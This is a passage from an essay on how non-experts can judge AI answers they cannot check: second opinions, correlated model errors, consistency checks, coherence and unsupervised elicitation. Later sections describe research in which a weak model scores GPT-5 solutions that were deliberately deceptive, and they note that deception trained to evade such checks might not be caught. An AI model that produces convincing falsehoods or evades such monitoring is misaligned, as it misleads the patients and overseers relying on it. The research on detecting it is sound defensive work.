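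They could measure these failures because they had the answers to the hard questions. A developer who used the same methods on questions nobody can answer would see nothing wrong. The haematologist can run a small version of their experiment. She sets aside the hardest cases whose answers she knows, estimates the system's reliability from the easier ones, and then checks whether the estimate holds for the hard ones. If it doesn't, she shouldn't extend it to claims that nobody can check.

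## Asking other experts and other models

If the patient can't check the recommendation herself, she can get a second opinion. Suppose she describes her case to a second AI system and it also recommends switching drugs. Whether she should now be more confident depends on why the two systems agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Let H be the claim that the new drug will suit her better than the old one, and suppose she is 50% confident in H. The first system, X, is right 80% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. X is therefore four times as likely to answer yes if H is true (0.8) as if H is false (0.2). If X answers yes, this likelihood ratio of 4 moves her odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and her confidence to 80%.

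The second system, Y, then says yes too. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio for both reports together is the product of two ratios:

[P(X says yes, if H is true) / P(X says yes, if H is false)] × [P(Y says yes, if X does and H is true) / P(Y says yes, if X does and H is false)]

She has already counted the first ratio, so Y's answer can change her estimate only through the second. If Y is also 80% accurate and its errors are independent of X's, the second ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her odds rise to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. If Y merely repeats X's yes, it will say yes whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 1 and she stays at 80%.

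This is why the agreement of a guru's followers adds no evidence once the novice knows what the guru thinks. Each follower contributes a ratio of 1, however many there are. The same is true of a rumour she hears from four people who all passed it on uncritically. Even a follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 40% of the time has a ratio of 1 (0.4/0.4) if he is as likely to repeat a false opinion as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

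X and Y are conditionally independent if, once we know whether H is true, learning X's answer doesn't change the probability of Y's answer. Such sources can still agree often. Two that are each 80% accurate will give the same answer to 68% of yes/no questions, because both are usually right. A second opinion can also be useful without full independence. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio of those rates is 1.5, and Y's agreement raises the patient's confidence from 80% to 86%.

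Goldman describes two ways a second expert could be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert might form a view without relying on the first, for example by witnessing the same event or running a separate experiment. Or the second might start from the first's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. A novice who has reason to believe that one of these happened can count the second opinion as further evidence. Otherwise, she learns little from the number of people on each side. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, Goldman would not think that a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs should side with the creationists.

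The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent of one another until they learned otherwise. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often share influences, even if they haven't influenced each other, and that novices can know this.

Sources can also be dependent without copying anyone. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that millions of people sex chickens by the way they strut, while one woman, Dawn, goes by their head movements. Each method is 90% reliable and nobody misapplies either. When the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says that it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. The millions count as one source, even if they discovered their method separately, because anyone could have predicted that they would all give the same answer. More generally, Barnett proposes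 that an opinion adds nothing if the novice could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions she already has. This test fits AI models well, since they rarely copy one another's answers when asked but may have learned the same method from the same texts.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle he thinks Goldman's argument rests on. He calls this the non-independence principle, and it holds that a wholly dependent opinion never adds weight to the opinion it depends on. Alves and Posselt explain his counterexample in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute. Someone hears a meteorologist forecast a cold day, then learns that several sensible people believe the forecast because they know his past forecasts were good.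 They can't assess the forecast itself and would repeat it even if it were wrong, but they may still be good judges of meteorologists. If they are, their trust in him is a reason to believe the forecast.

A calculation supports him. Suppose the meteorologist is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. The forecast alone raises the novice's confidence in what it predicts from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that a neighbour accepts 90% of forecasts from good meteorologists and 30% from bad ones. If the neighbour accepts this forecast, the novice has some evidence that the meteorologist is good, and the novice's confidence in the forecast rises to 80%.

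However, the neighbour also passes Goldman's test. False forecasts come more often from bad meteorologists, whom she tends not to believe. She accepts about 69% of his true forecasts and 40% of his false ones, so the second ratio is about 1.7. From the novice's point of view, she is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, even though she never thinks about the weather. Coady has shown that someone who defers entirely to an expert can still supply evidence, but the formula holds and gives the right answer in his example.

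In reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Barnett also argues that the evidence comes from the neighbour's good opinion of the meteorologist, not from her agreement with him today. If the novice already knew that the neighbour had looked into the meteorologist's record and approved, she could have predicted the agreement and should gain nothing from it. A neighbour who approved of him but didn't know today's forecast would be just as useful.

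Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on several hundred of its past cases and decides to use it. The decision is evidence that the system is reliable, even if nobody there can assess its advice on the patient's mutation. A doctor at the hospital who reads the system's recommendation aloud to her adds no further evidence. If nine other hospitals adopt the system because the first one did, their decisions add none either, because they all rest on the same test.

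Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's *What to Believe Now* accepts the argument about judges of experts but not Coady's claim that a rumour normally becomes more credible as it spreads. Coady thinks people filter out implausible rumours before passing them on. Alexandra answers that a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, and gives the blood libel against Jews in medieval Europe as an example. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but the people who hear them often know something about the matter and care whether it is true. A claim that has spread across thousands of web pages, and from there into the training data of several AI systems, may not have been filtered by such people.

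### How often language models make the same mistake

The easiest second opinion to get is another answer from the same model. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second answer can differ from the first and reveal a mistake. But asking repeatedly only shows you what the model says most often. Suppose that on 80% of questions a model gives the right answer nine times in ten, and on the other 20% it gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten and the right answer otherwise. One answer is right 74% of the time. The most common of a hundred answers is right almost 80% of the time, and asking more times can't raise that above 80%.

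Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other, Helm, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, they matched 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection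 between the two models.

Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. This is a problem for a user who simply consults the two best models available, because they may share mistakes. Part of the similarity may come from wrong answer keys, since two accurate models that both give the right answer when the key is wrong will appear to share an error.

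To judge how far to trust an answer the models agree on, a user needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same question, in addition to these percentages. The table shows why, using two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options.

| How the models err | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, choosing wrong options at random | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
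| Independently, but choosing the same wrong option 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Both wrong on 15% of questions, choosing the same wrong option 60% of the time | 75% | 9% | 89% |
| The second repeats the first | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Popular wrong options alone cause only a small drop. The large drop comes when the models find the same questions hard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures both problems. It takes several answers from each model, pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, and discards the pairs in which both are right. The score is the share of the remaining pairs in which both answers are the same wrong one. The four rows of the table would score about 4%, 7%, 36% and 100%.

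*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. Some of the 15 may have been much less accurate than 70%, which would also lower the vote's accuracy, but the agreement on wrong options makes shared misconceptions the more likely main cause of the shortfall.

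At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time. Unanimity among many models may therefore be good evidence on questions like these, even though a bare majority is not. Unanimity looks like weaker evidence on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them, or 13%. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it confidently. The sample is very small, and at least one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

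None of these studies tests the newest models, and all of them use questions with a fixed list of options that includes a tempting wrong answer. Models may make more varied mistakes on open questions. Still, the results support Goldman over Pollock, at least for AI. Two models may not be independent even if different companies made them.

### Credentials and evaluators

The patient can ask how others rate the source instead of whether they agree with its recommendation. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university certifies students who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. If the whole field is wrong, a degree certifies that the student has learned its errors. He cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, which had many credentials but whose real expertise Dawes found very doubtful.

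American courts have also relied on the opinions of other experts to judge scientific testimony. From 1923, courts that followed the leading test admitted such testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several considerations. Another is peer review, which also depends on other experts' judgment.

A benchmark score is the closest thing an AI system has to a degree. Unlike with a degree, anyone can see which questions the system had to answer. But a score is only as reliable as the answer key, and it measures performance only on the benchmark's questions. A high score on medical licensing questions is some evidence that the system knows standard haematology, but much weaker evidence that it knows about a rare mutation that may not have a textbook chapter.

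When nobody has an answer key, evaluators often ask another model to grade. Kim and colleagues tried this on questions whose answers they knew. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. This effect was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. As with a faulty answer key, a source that shares the judge's mistakes can outscore one that is always right. The same happens when human graders rely on their own opinions.

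An evaluator who checks answers against events or laboratory results avoids this problem, and one who is independent of the developer at least has no product to promote. A novice should therefore find out how the evaluator learned the right answers, who paid for the work, and whether the evaluator tested the version of the model she is using.

Human specialists can also check parts of the answer. The pharmacist can judge whether the new drug interacts with the patient's other medicines, and a statistician can judge whether the two trials were large enough to support their conclusions. A geneticist can say whether mutations of this kind usually affect how the body breaks down drugs. Even together, these approvals don't amount to approval of the recommendation. Nobody has yet judged whether the trial results apply to someone with her mutation, and that is the step most likely to be wrong. She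 should ask each specialist which claims they checked, which they took for granted, and whether they consulted an AI system. If the geneticist asked the same system, he may only be repeating its answer.

### Choosing a second source

A checker may have to choose between a more accurate source and a more independent one. Suppose again that the first system is 80% accurate on yes/no questions. The patient can consult an unrelated source that is 70% accurate, or a stronger model that makes some of the same mistakes as the first. The stronger model agrees with 97% of the first system's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so it is about 88% accurate.

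| Second source | Confidence in the first answer if the two agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, 70% accurate | 90% | 63% |
| Related, 88% accurate | 89% | 19% |

Agreement is slightly more informative when it comes from the weaker source, but disagreement is far more informative when it comes from the stronger one, which rarely rejects a right answer. If the patient wants to catch a mistake, she should choose the related but more accurate model. If several strong models already agree, another is unlikely to add much, and she would do better with something that works differently, such as a blood test, a specialist who has treated similar patients, or a search of the trial reports.

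The haematologist will rarely know these percentages, but she can estimate them by giving both systems past cases with known outcomes and counting how often they make the same mistake.

The second source should not see the first answer before giving its own, because the mention of someone else's opinion can sway it, as it swayed most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested. The patient can keep the second opinion blind as follows:

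1. Open a new conversation with any stored memory switched off, or go to a doctor who has not read the first answer.
2. Give the original facts of the case, not the first system's summary, which may have left out whatever it overlooked.
3. Ask which treatment is best, not whether switching is right.
4. Save the reply, and only then show the second source the first answer and ask it to look for mistakes.

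The last step uses Goldman's other route, in which one source examines another's reasons. Barnett considers a student who copies his neighbour's exam answers but has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting any mistake. If the neighbour is right 80% of the time and the student never spoils a right answer, the student's agreement raises confidence in an answer to 89%. His agreement would add nothing if he reread every answer but never changed any. The haematologist can test whether a model catches mistakes by giving it some answers she knows are wrong.

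The patient should also decide beforehand how many sources to consult, and count them all. If the recommendation is wrong and each source is independent and 80% accurate, a patient who keeps asking until one approves it has a two-in-three chance of getting approval within five attempts.

### When the two disagree

If two independent, equally accurate sources give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their reports cancel out and the patient is back at 50%. She has still learned that at least one of them is wrong about her case. Asking a third model to break the tie helps only if it is not closely related to either of the first two. Otherwise it will tend to agree with the model it is related to, and she will have counted one opinion twice.

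When two sources give conflicting answers, it usually helps to find the claim on which they differ. Suppose a patient asks two AI systems whether to switch drugs. The first recommends switching because two trials favoured the new drug, and the second recommends staying on her current drug because those trials excluded patients with her mutation. The patient can't tell which treatment is better, but she can read the list of exclusions in the trial reports. She might never have thought to check it if both systems had agreed.

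Sometimes the disagreement comes down to something the patient can't look up, such as how strongly the mutation affects the old drug. She can then take that one question to the haematologist, who is more likely to be able to answer it than to settle the whole case. If the haematologist doesn't know either by the end of the week, she should give the two systems' recommendations only their combined weight, which may be none. If it is none, she would do what she and her doctor would have done without them.

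## Testing answers for consistency

When two sources contradict each other, the patient learns that at least one of them is wrong, even if she can't tell which. She can get the same kind of evidence from a single system by asking it questions whose answers must be consistent. Suppose it puts her chance of reaching a normal platelet count within three weeks of switching drugs at 70% and, in another conversation, puts her chance of reaching one within six weeks at 60%. She can tell without knowing any haematology that at least one figure is wrong, because anyone who gets there within three weeks also gets there within six.

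Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea into a general method for systems that people can't grade. The checker needs a rule for how the true answers to related questions must be related. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the rule is sound, one violation proves that the model has made a mistake somewhere, even if the checker knows none of the true answers.

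Finding no contradictions proves much less than finding some. Suppose the haematologist has 200 yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer yet. She asks the system each question in two wordings and gets opposite answers on 40 of them. Exactly one answer in each of those 40 pairs is right, so she knows without an answer key that at most 360 of the 400 answers, or 90%, are right. But the system could be wrong both times on all of the other 160 questions, which would bring its accuracy down to 10%. If it had never contradicted itself, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

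### How to run the checks

1. Open a new conversation for each question, with any stored memory switched off.
2. Ask the same question several times in the same words, to find out how much the answers vary by chance.
3. Rephrase the question. The patient can name the two drugs in the opposite order, or leave out that her doctor prefers one of them. Neither change affects which drug is better.
4. Reverse it. The chance that her count will recover and the chance that it won't should add up to 100%.
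5. Ask for probabilities that other answers imply. The chance of recovering without side effects can't be higher than the chance of recovering.
6. Change one fact in a direction that should matter. If she adds a history of serious bleeding, the system should not become less worried about bleeding.

The questioner should decide beforehand how large a difference between answers counts as a contradiction, and check that her rewordings of a question mean the same thing. A question about what will happen "within three weeks" may have a different correct answer from one about what will happen "in about three weeks".

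Suppose a patient asks the system how likely she is to recover, and it says 70%. When she asks how likely she is not to recover, it says 50%. If it were willing to bet at those prices, someone could sell it a 70p ticket that pays £1 if she recovers and a 50p ticket that pays £1 if she doesn't. The seller would collect £1.20 and pay out £1 either way. Whatever the right probability is, at least one of the system's two figures must be off by at least ten points.

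She can repair the contradiction by lowering both figures by ten points, to 60% and 40%. This improves the combined Brier score whatever happens, from 0.34 to 0.32 if she recovers and from 0.74 to 0.72 if she doesn't. The gain is small because most of any error lies in the estimate underlying both figures, which the adjustment doesn't change.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with chess. People know that the best programs are better than any human because they win, but usually can't tell whether a program has judged a particular position correctly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its score should not change if the two players swap sides, or if someone rotates a board that has no pawns and no possibility of castling. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move,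 and nearly the same after the move that Leela itself recommends. The table shows how often the scores before and after such a change differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
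| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated that Black had a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Large contradictions were rare, so a checker who picked positions at random would need more than 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a rotation that changed the score by more than 0.5. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before scoring cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues then used a program that kept altering positions to make the contradictions worse, and it found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random sampling did. A few dozen consistent answers from a very capable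 source are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't make rare, serious mistakes. The contradictions are also a poor reason to ignore Leela, which still plays far better than anyone who might dismiss it because of them.

For forecasting, the researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions with 1,220 variants, most of them about events whose outcomes nobody could yet check. In one check, they asked for world records or running totals in successive years. The predicted men's 100-metre record, for example, can't get slower over time. In another, they used Bayes' rule, which says that the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. They rated each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

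| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Several wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The figures for Bayes' rule look worse partly because of the scale. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation, while in the first check the sum of the two probabilities had to miss 100% by more than 20 points. Random variation, measured by asking the identical question four times, accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found by rewording.

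When the models were told to work out the opposite question and answer both together, GPT-4's strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its violations on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. A developer could therefore train a model to pass common checks without making it more consistent elsewhere. The models tested date from 2023, and AI forecasters have since nearly caught up with Metaculus's professionals, so these violation rates are weak evidence about current systems.

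Bail decisions are hard to grade because nobody learns whether a suspect who was refused bail would have committed another crime. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each of 1,560 suspects' records. Each version was plainly better or worse for the suspect, for instance because a misdemeanour was changed to a felony. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one.

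Researchers also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact changed the model's decision only when the model had been close to undecided. But when they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions became "violation". They had to look inside the model to find that fact, which an ordinary user can't do.

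### What a pass is worth

Passing a consistency test is evidence of knowledge only if a source without knowledge would probably have failed it. A judge who refuses bail to everyone would pass the bail test perfectly. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, gives the same answer however the question is worded, and obeys Bayes' rule.

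Suppose a question has ten possible answers and three people separately guess at random. The second and third guessers each have a one in ten chance of matching the first, so all three agree 1% of the time. If three people who know the subject would agree 90% of the time, agreement is 90 times as probable among them as among guessers. But someone who makes up an answer and remembers it will repeat it almost every time, about as reliably as an honest expert would. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the checker learns almost nothing from the consistency.

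A patient can test an AI system's answer by asking the same question in several fresh conversations. If the system invents a trial result each time, the results may well differ, which can reveal the guessing. But if it learned a false claim in training, it will probably repeat the claim in every conversation, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

People's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man had written. Nobody switched to the other post when the order of a pair changed, but they were right on 60% of the 100 test pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

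### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated a broader version of this question in terms of coherence, the degree to which a set of claims fit together and support one another. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the part of the debate that uses probability. Its author, Erik Olsson, proved some of the main results.

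In 1946 C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but there are so many false stories the witnesses could have told that their agreement would be very surprising unless the story were true. Lewis thought this worked only if each witness had some credibility to begin with. In 1985 Laurence BonJour argued that witnesses need no initial credibility if they are independent and agree enough.

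The arithmetic of likelihood ratios supports Lewis. A report that is worthless by itself has a ratio of 1, and the ratios of conditionally independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports together still have a ratio of 1. Michael Huemer gave an argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

Agreement among independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each has little credibility. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness has a 10% chance of having seen the culprit and otherwise names one of the ten at random. One witness who names John raises the chance that he is guilty from 10% to 19%. Three who independently name him raise it to 51%, and six raise it to 91%. If none of them could have seen anything, the chance stays at 10% however many name him.

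BonJour's defenders have questioned the assumptions. William Roche interprets a witness without credibility, in BonJour's sense, as one whose report leaves the story 50% likely. But if there are ten suspects, a report that raises the chance that John did it from 10% to 50% is strong evidence, and two such reports would raise it to 90%. Huemer later decided that the standard conditions don't express what people mean by independence or lack of credibility, and withdrew his objection. BonJour gradually moved away from his original position.

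Coherence can therefore strengthen a source's credibility on a subject but probably can't create it. If the system knows nothing about the patient's mutation, its answers about the mutation may be perfectly consistent and still worthless.

### A better story is not always a likelier one

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. In the encyclopedia's example, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together poorly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but they can't be more likely to all be true.

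Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this leaves out the evidence from Rick's report. Suppose that before anyone speaks, there is a 49% chance that Tweety is a bird that flies, a 1% chance that Tweety is a penguin, and a 50% chance that Tweety is neither a bird nor able to fly. Each witness answers one yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 4%. After Rick has spoken, the chance that all three are right is about 14%, so the more coherent set of reports is also the more probable one.

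This reply depends on Rick being a separate witness. When an AI system explains how the patient's mutation, her low platelet count and the failure of her old drug fit together, the whole account comes from one source. If the system would have produced an equally neat explanation even if its other claims were false, the explanation gives her another claim to believe but no new evidence. Klein and Warfield's conclusion still holds in her case.

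In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that, even with separate witnesses, no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations always gives the higher score to the set of claims more likely to be true. They showed that, for two sets of three claims, which set is more likely to be true can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. This table shows two such sets, made up for illustration, in which a separate witness reports that each claim is true.

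| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one is false | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly two are false | 0% | 80% |
| All three are false | 70% | 0% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from 80% accurate witnesses | 62% | 57% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from 95% accurate witnesses | 90% | 93% |

A measure that ranks A as more coherent will be wrong about witnesses who are 95% accurate, and one that ranks B higher will be wrong about witnesses who are 80% accurate. In 2005 Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who tell exactly the same story. He showed that if the story's initial probability can vary, any measure sensitive to it will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable case. Both proofs assume that the witnesses are independent and have some credibility, the conditions most favourable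 to coherence.

These theorems show that greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher probability, but coherence can still be a useful rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's simulations, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable, by almost all the established measures. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that in a typical case, greater coherence by some measures makes it more probable that the sources are reliable. Schubert later proved that no measure does this in every case. Some philosophers also reject assumptions in the impossibility proofs, such as what to hold fixed when comparing two sets. Few dispute that incoherence is a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

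### Consistency that is costly to fake

Consistent answers are most informative when a source that didn't know the truth would have struggled to give them. The haematologist might therefore ask, in separate conversations, how much the mutation slows the body's removal of the old drug, how long half of a dose takes to disappear, and what concentration to expect in the patient's blood. These numbers are linked. For example, if the body removes the drug at half the normal rate, a steady dose should produce twice the normal concentration. If the system invents each number separately, they will rarely fit together.

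But a capable system may invent the claim that the mutation halves the removal rate and correctly calculate its other numbers from it, so consistency shows only that the answers have a common basis. The haematologist should therefore check them against something the system doesn't control, such as the laboratory's measurement of the drug in the patient's blood. Because the answers are consistent, a normal drug level would be evidence against every number the system calculated from that claim.

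Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that a lie that fits with many related answers is much harder to construct than one that looks plausible alone. They asked GPT-5 to solve groups of about five related mathematics problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to be incorrect but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, for which the mathematics was too hard, then scored the solutions. When it scored each solution separately, it assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. When Qiu and colleagues instead measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became together than apart, the honest ones scored higher, so the small model could distinguish them from the deceptive ones.

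Qiu and colleagues also say that making answers plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. Their experiment doesn't show this, because GPT-5 had been told to lie and had no reason to make its lies support one another. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the method would catch deception that arose naturally or was trained to evade it. A source that worked from one false theory throughout might well score highly.

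### Extracting answers by maximising coherence

Some researchers use coherence to get answers from a model as well as to test them. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), introduced by Wen and colleagues in June 2025, labels a set of statements as true or false without any known answers. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For example, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled true, the model will predict the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests".

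The method starts by randomly labeling a few statements, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions this creates, such as two different answers to one question both being labeled true. It keeps the new label if the whole set's score improves. The score measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, minus a penalty for contradictions. Early in the search, the method also often keeps labels that lower the score slightly, to avoid getting stuck.

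Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on known answers, training on human judgments, and contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS is an older method that relies mainly on logical consistency. It looks inside a model for a signal that gives opposite values to a statement and its denial. The table shows accuracy on questions the researchers could grade.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on people's labels | Training on known answers |
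|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | – | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | – | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% | – |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | – | 79.7% | – | 80.5% |

The method reached 80% on the blog posts, where people scored 60%. The model had already learned from text to recognise the bloggers' sex, so nobody had to teach it. If a weaker overseer had trained the model on people's answers, much of that ability would have been lost.

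The low scores for CCS suggest that logical consistency contributes little to finding the right answers. The task about replies shows one reason. Its only rule is that reply A can't be better than reply B while B is also better than A, and a set of judgments would still obey that rule if every judgment were reversed. ICM instead relies on the model's existing knowledge to find the right judgments, because that knowledge makes some labels easier to predict than others. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency requirement, results on misconceptions got only moderately worse, but on the replies the search almost always gave every item the same label.

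They also designed a task that the method could not do. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. The method had to choose the better poem without being told what the user liked, and did no better than guessing. A rare mutation could pose a similar problem. If the training text contains almost nothing about it, the method may still produce consistent labels, but they would reflect something other than the facts about the mutation.

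In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with rewards derived from ICM's labels and the other with rewards from high-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the ICM version scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This result is weaker evidence than the tests with answer keys because another Anthropic model graded the assistants and most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

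### Where the answers come from

Qiu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why methods like this work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the probability a model assigns to all of them together. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Ketchup on fries and mustard on burgers are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose both. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise on both, although it is not the most popular choice for either food.

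They conclude that the supervision came from the text on which the model was originally trained. This agrees with Lewis, because coherence adds to the credibility that the model's earlier training gave it. They prove that, among a family of methods that favour simple, predictable sets of answers, the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from using the model that best approximates the process that generated the true answers. In practice, that usually means a model trained on as much text as possible. They caution that a method with the best guarantee may still be less accurate than others in typical cases, and that they have not compared it with its rivals. They also conjecture that maximising coherence alone can be equivalent to also training on known answers.

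Coherence could favour a falsehood. Suppose 30% of the texts about a disease repeat the same false account of its cause and treatment, while the accurate texts describe both in several different ways. The false account could then be the most probable combination of cause and treatment, even if most texts reject it. Qiu and colleagues answer that a model's training makes most such accounts score poorly, because they contradict so much else in the data. They leave open whether the data are enough to single out the truth.

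Too much optimisation can also make answers less accurate. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 school mathematics questions and then revise its answers over 40 rounds, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose on average from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run, usually about halfway through, averaged 45.9%, although some of that peak must be luck because they picked the best round afterwards. They recommend stopping when accuracy starts to fall, but a user without an answer key can't see when that happens.

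### When something else is more salient than truth

A model's labels may be consistent because they follow something other than truth. For example, political leaning misled most of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested on public statements. A method that calls every left-leaning claim true and its denial false can obey the rules of logic perfectly.

Canavan and colleagues repeated the test with comments from a news site, asking whether each comment was sexually explicit. Almost all the methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples and then labels them again using its own earlier labels as a guide. Earlier work had found this about as accurate as ICM with much less compute, so they used it instead. But it too had followed political leaning instead of accuracy, so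 its success on the comments is no reason to trust it elsewhere. They explain the failures by proposing that toxicity and political leaning are more salient to the model. Since they inferred this from the failures themselves, it does little to help a user predict which feature a method will follow on a new question.

For the patient, the salient feature might be which treatment most doctors recommend. A system that always gave the conventional answer would stay consistent however the question was reworded or reversed. It would be right about most patients, but possibly not about someone with her mutation. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method that tracks the wrong feature might seem to work until it fails badly, for example if developers used it to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

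## Judging an argument you could not have produced

A system that always gave the conventional answer could pass every consistency test, so the patient also asks why she should switch drugs. Suppose the system gives her this argument:

1. Her mutation slows the breakdown of the old drug.
2. The old drug has therefore built up in her blood.
3. High levels of the old drug lower the platelet count.
4. The body removes the new drug by a different route, which the mutation does not affect.
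5. So she should switch to the new drug.

She can have a laboratory test the second claim, and the prescribing information for the old drug should mention the third.

### Premises and support

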